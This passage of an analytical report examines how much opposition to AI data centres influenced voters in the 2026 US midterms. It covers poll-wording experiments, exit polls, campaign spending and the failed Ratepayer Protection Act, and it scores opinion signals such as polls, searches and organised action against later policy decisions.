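| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3 |
| TrueDot, 29 October | Most important issue in their vote | 3 |
| AP Voter Poll | "Crucial" | About 25 |
| NBC News exit poll | "Crucial" (AI and data centres together) | 23 |
| NBC News exit poll | "Crucial" or "major" factor (AI and data centres together) | 56 |
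| TrueDot, asked whether they mattered, then how much | Influenced their vote | 33 |
| TrueDot, asked only how much | Influenced their vote "a lot" or "some" | 57 |

TrueDot isolated the effect of question wording by randomly splitting 1,952 registered voters into two halves. One half was asked directly how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote. The other half was first asked whether the positions had influenced it at all, and only those who said yes were asked how much. The gap between the halves was 24 points, with a margin of error of about 5 points given a design effect of 1.5. OpenAI paid for the survey and had an interest in data centres looking unimportant, but the random split protects the comparison between the halves, and NBC News also got 3% on a similar question.

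The figures can all be accurate. A voter might call data centres a major factor because she expects one to raise her electricity bill, and still name the cost of living as her most important issue. NBC News let voters call several issues crucial or major, and 90% said so of government corruption and 89% of the cost of living. The AP Voter Poll surveyed about 80,000 voters (PBS News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (2026) reports that about four in ten of them named the economy as the top issue and three in ten the state of democracy, which left about three in ten for all other issues.

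An issue that few people rank first can still matter in a close race. Democrat Sherrod Brown beat Husted in Ohio by about five points after calling him "the face of data centers". If 3% of voters switched from Husted to Brown over data centres, the margin would have moved by 6 points. If 0.75% switched, it would have moved by 1.5 points. Surveys that ask voters to name their most important issue can't show which figure is closer to the actual share who switched.

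Voters who opposed data centres mostly backed Democrats. In Ohio, CBS News (2026) found that those who opposed one in their community voted for Brown, the Democrat. But Democrats were more opposed to begin with (87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans opposed a local data centre in CBS exit polls), so this isn't evidence that the issue changed votes. In an invented electorate with these rates of opposition, made up of 500 people who always vote Democratic and 500 who always vote Republican, 58% of data centre opponents would vote Democratic, compared with 25% of everyone else, although the issue changed nobody's vote. The same problem affects the 21-point Democratic advantage on data centres that Climate Power, an advocacy group, found in its own exit poll (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026)).

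Candidates' results are also hard to interpret. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats who took hard lines on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, but Democrats won widely that night. Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their adverts tended to do worse than those who didn't, and suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, leaving Democrats less to attack. Campaigns may also have used these adverts mostly in difficult races.

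Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication were "boosters" of AI on its scorecard. This would link being a booster to losing only if boosters were less common among the Republicans who won. If 85% of all House Republicans were boosters, a random group of 15 would include about 13.

Campaign money went to both sides of the AI debate. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on adverts against data centres, according to Newsweek. Leading the Future, a pro-AI political fund whose donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent millions through a network of groups. Ruddock writes that the fund achieved little with the money, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also reports that pro-AI groups struggled.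 Spending is a weak independent signal because campaigns choose what to attack partly from polls.

AI in general seems to have been less of a partisan issue than data centres. In September, 23% of adults trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party, according to Labow. When TrueDot asked voters what worried them most about data centres, 23% chose higher electricity bills and 15% chose the harms of AI, so opposition to data centres was not mainly about AI. Lundry concludes that the election was about the cost of living and that data centres were the part of that issue voters could see.

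Favourability did not predict the congressional election result. In an NBC News poll in March 2026, 26% of voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively. Nolan notes that only Iran and the Democratic Party were less popular, but the Democrats won control of Congress eight months later.

A researcher could measure how many votes data centres moved by comparing precincts near proposed sites with similar precincts elsewhere. If the issue moved many votes, the swing against candidates who supported data centres should be larger near the sites. This method would not rely on voters' explanations of their own choices, which TrueDot's experiment shows are inconsistent.

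### Congress: demand without a law

In September 2026, Congress had fairly clear polling on what the public wanted on AI. Labow reports that about eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it.

Republicans in Congress responded to the narrower complaint about electricity bills. The Ratepayer Protection Act, which Husted sponsored, aimed to stop households and small businesses from paying for the grid upgrades that data centres need. Newsweek describes it as a last-ditch effort to change the politics of AI. It failed to pass, and Husted lost his seat. Local organising and polls on data centres had both risen sharply beforehand. They correctly signalled that Congress would take up the subject, but were false signals that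 it would pass this bill.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

In the table, "unrelated" means that the signal rose over a different subject, and "quiet" means that it stayed flat and no decision followed.

| Decision | General attitudes | Polls on the specific issue | AI as a voting issue | Searches | Posts | Slang | Organised action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local data-centre decisions, 2025 | Miss | No data | No data | No data | No data | Miss | Hit |
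| Senate vote | Miss | Hit | No data | No data | Unrelated | Miss | Hit |
| California law | Miss | No data | No data | No data | Unrelated | Unrelated | Hit |
| European Commission proposal | Miss | No data | No data | No data | No data | No data | Hit |
| New York law | Miss | No data | No data | No data | Unrelated | Unrelated | Hit |
| Ratepayer Protection Act | Quiet | False alarm | No data | No data | No data | No data | False alarm |
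| Local ballot measures, 2026 | Miss | Hit | Miss | No data | No data | Unrelated | Hit |

"No data" means that nobody seems to have published a suitable measure. Researchers could still get one for these dates from Google's search index, if they first checked what people were looking for when they typed each term. The unrelated posts before the Senate vote were about pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, and they surged in March 2025. The unrelated slang in 2026 was "slopaganda", which spread with coverage of the election campaign.

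Organised action has the best record in the table, but the table overstates how well it predicts change. Groups organise for and against almost every serious bill, so the signal is nearly always present. American states considered more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and enacted a small fraction of them, and many of the failed bills must also have had organised supporters. The record also looks better because the signals were scored after the event, when it is easy to notice the letter from the side that won. In the data-centre cases, organising was also part of the decision itself, since residents' signatures put some of the measures on the ballot.

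Organised action was right about six of the seven decisions, but this could also be due to chance. If each of the seven signals had an even chance of being right about each decision, the probability that at least one would get six or more right is about 36%.

A proper test would need many more decisions, including some that had the opposite outcome. A researcher could apply Bromley-Trujillo and Poe's method to AI by counting the laws each state passes each year and checking whether the previous year's polls, searches or group membership predict them. Data-centre proposals would make a larger sample. For every proposal in a state, a researcher could record when any opposition group formed and the latest local poll, then compare the projects that went ahead with those that didn't. This comparison needs the approved projects, which counts of cancellations leave out.
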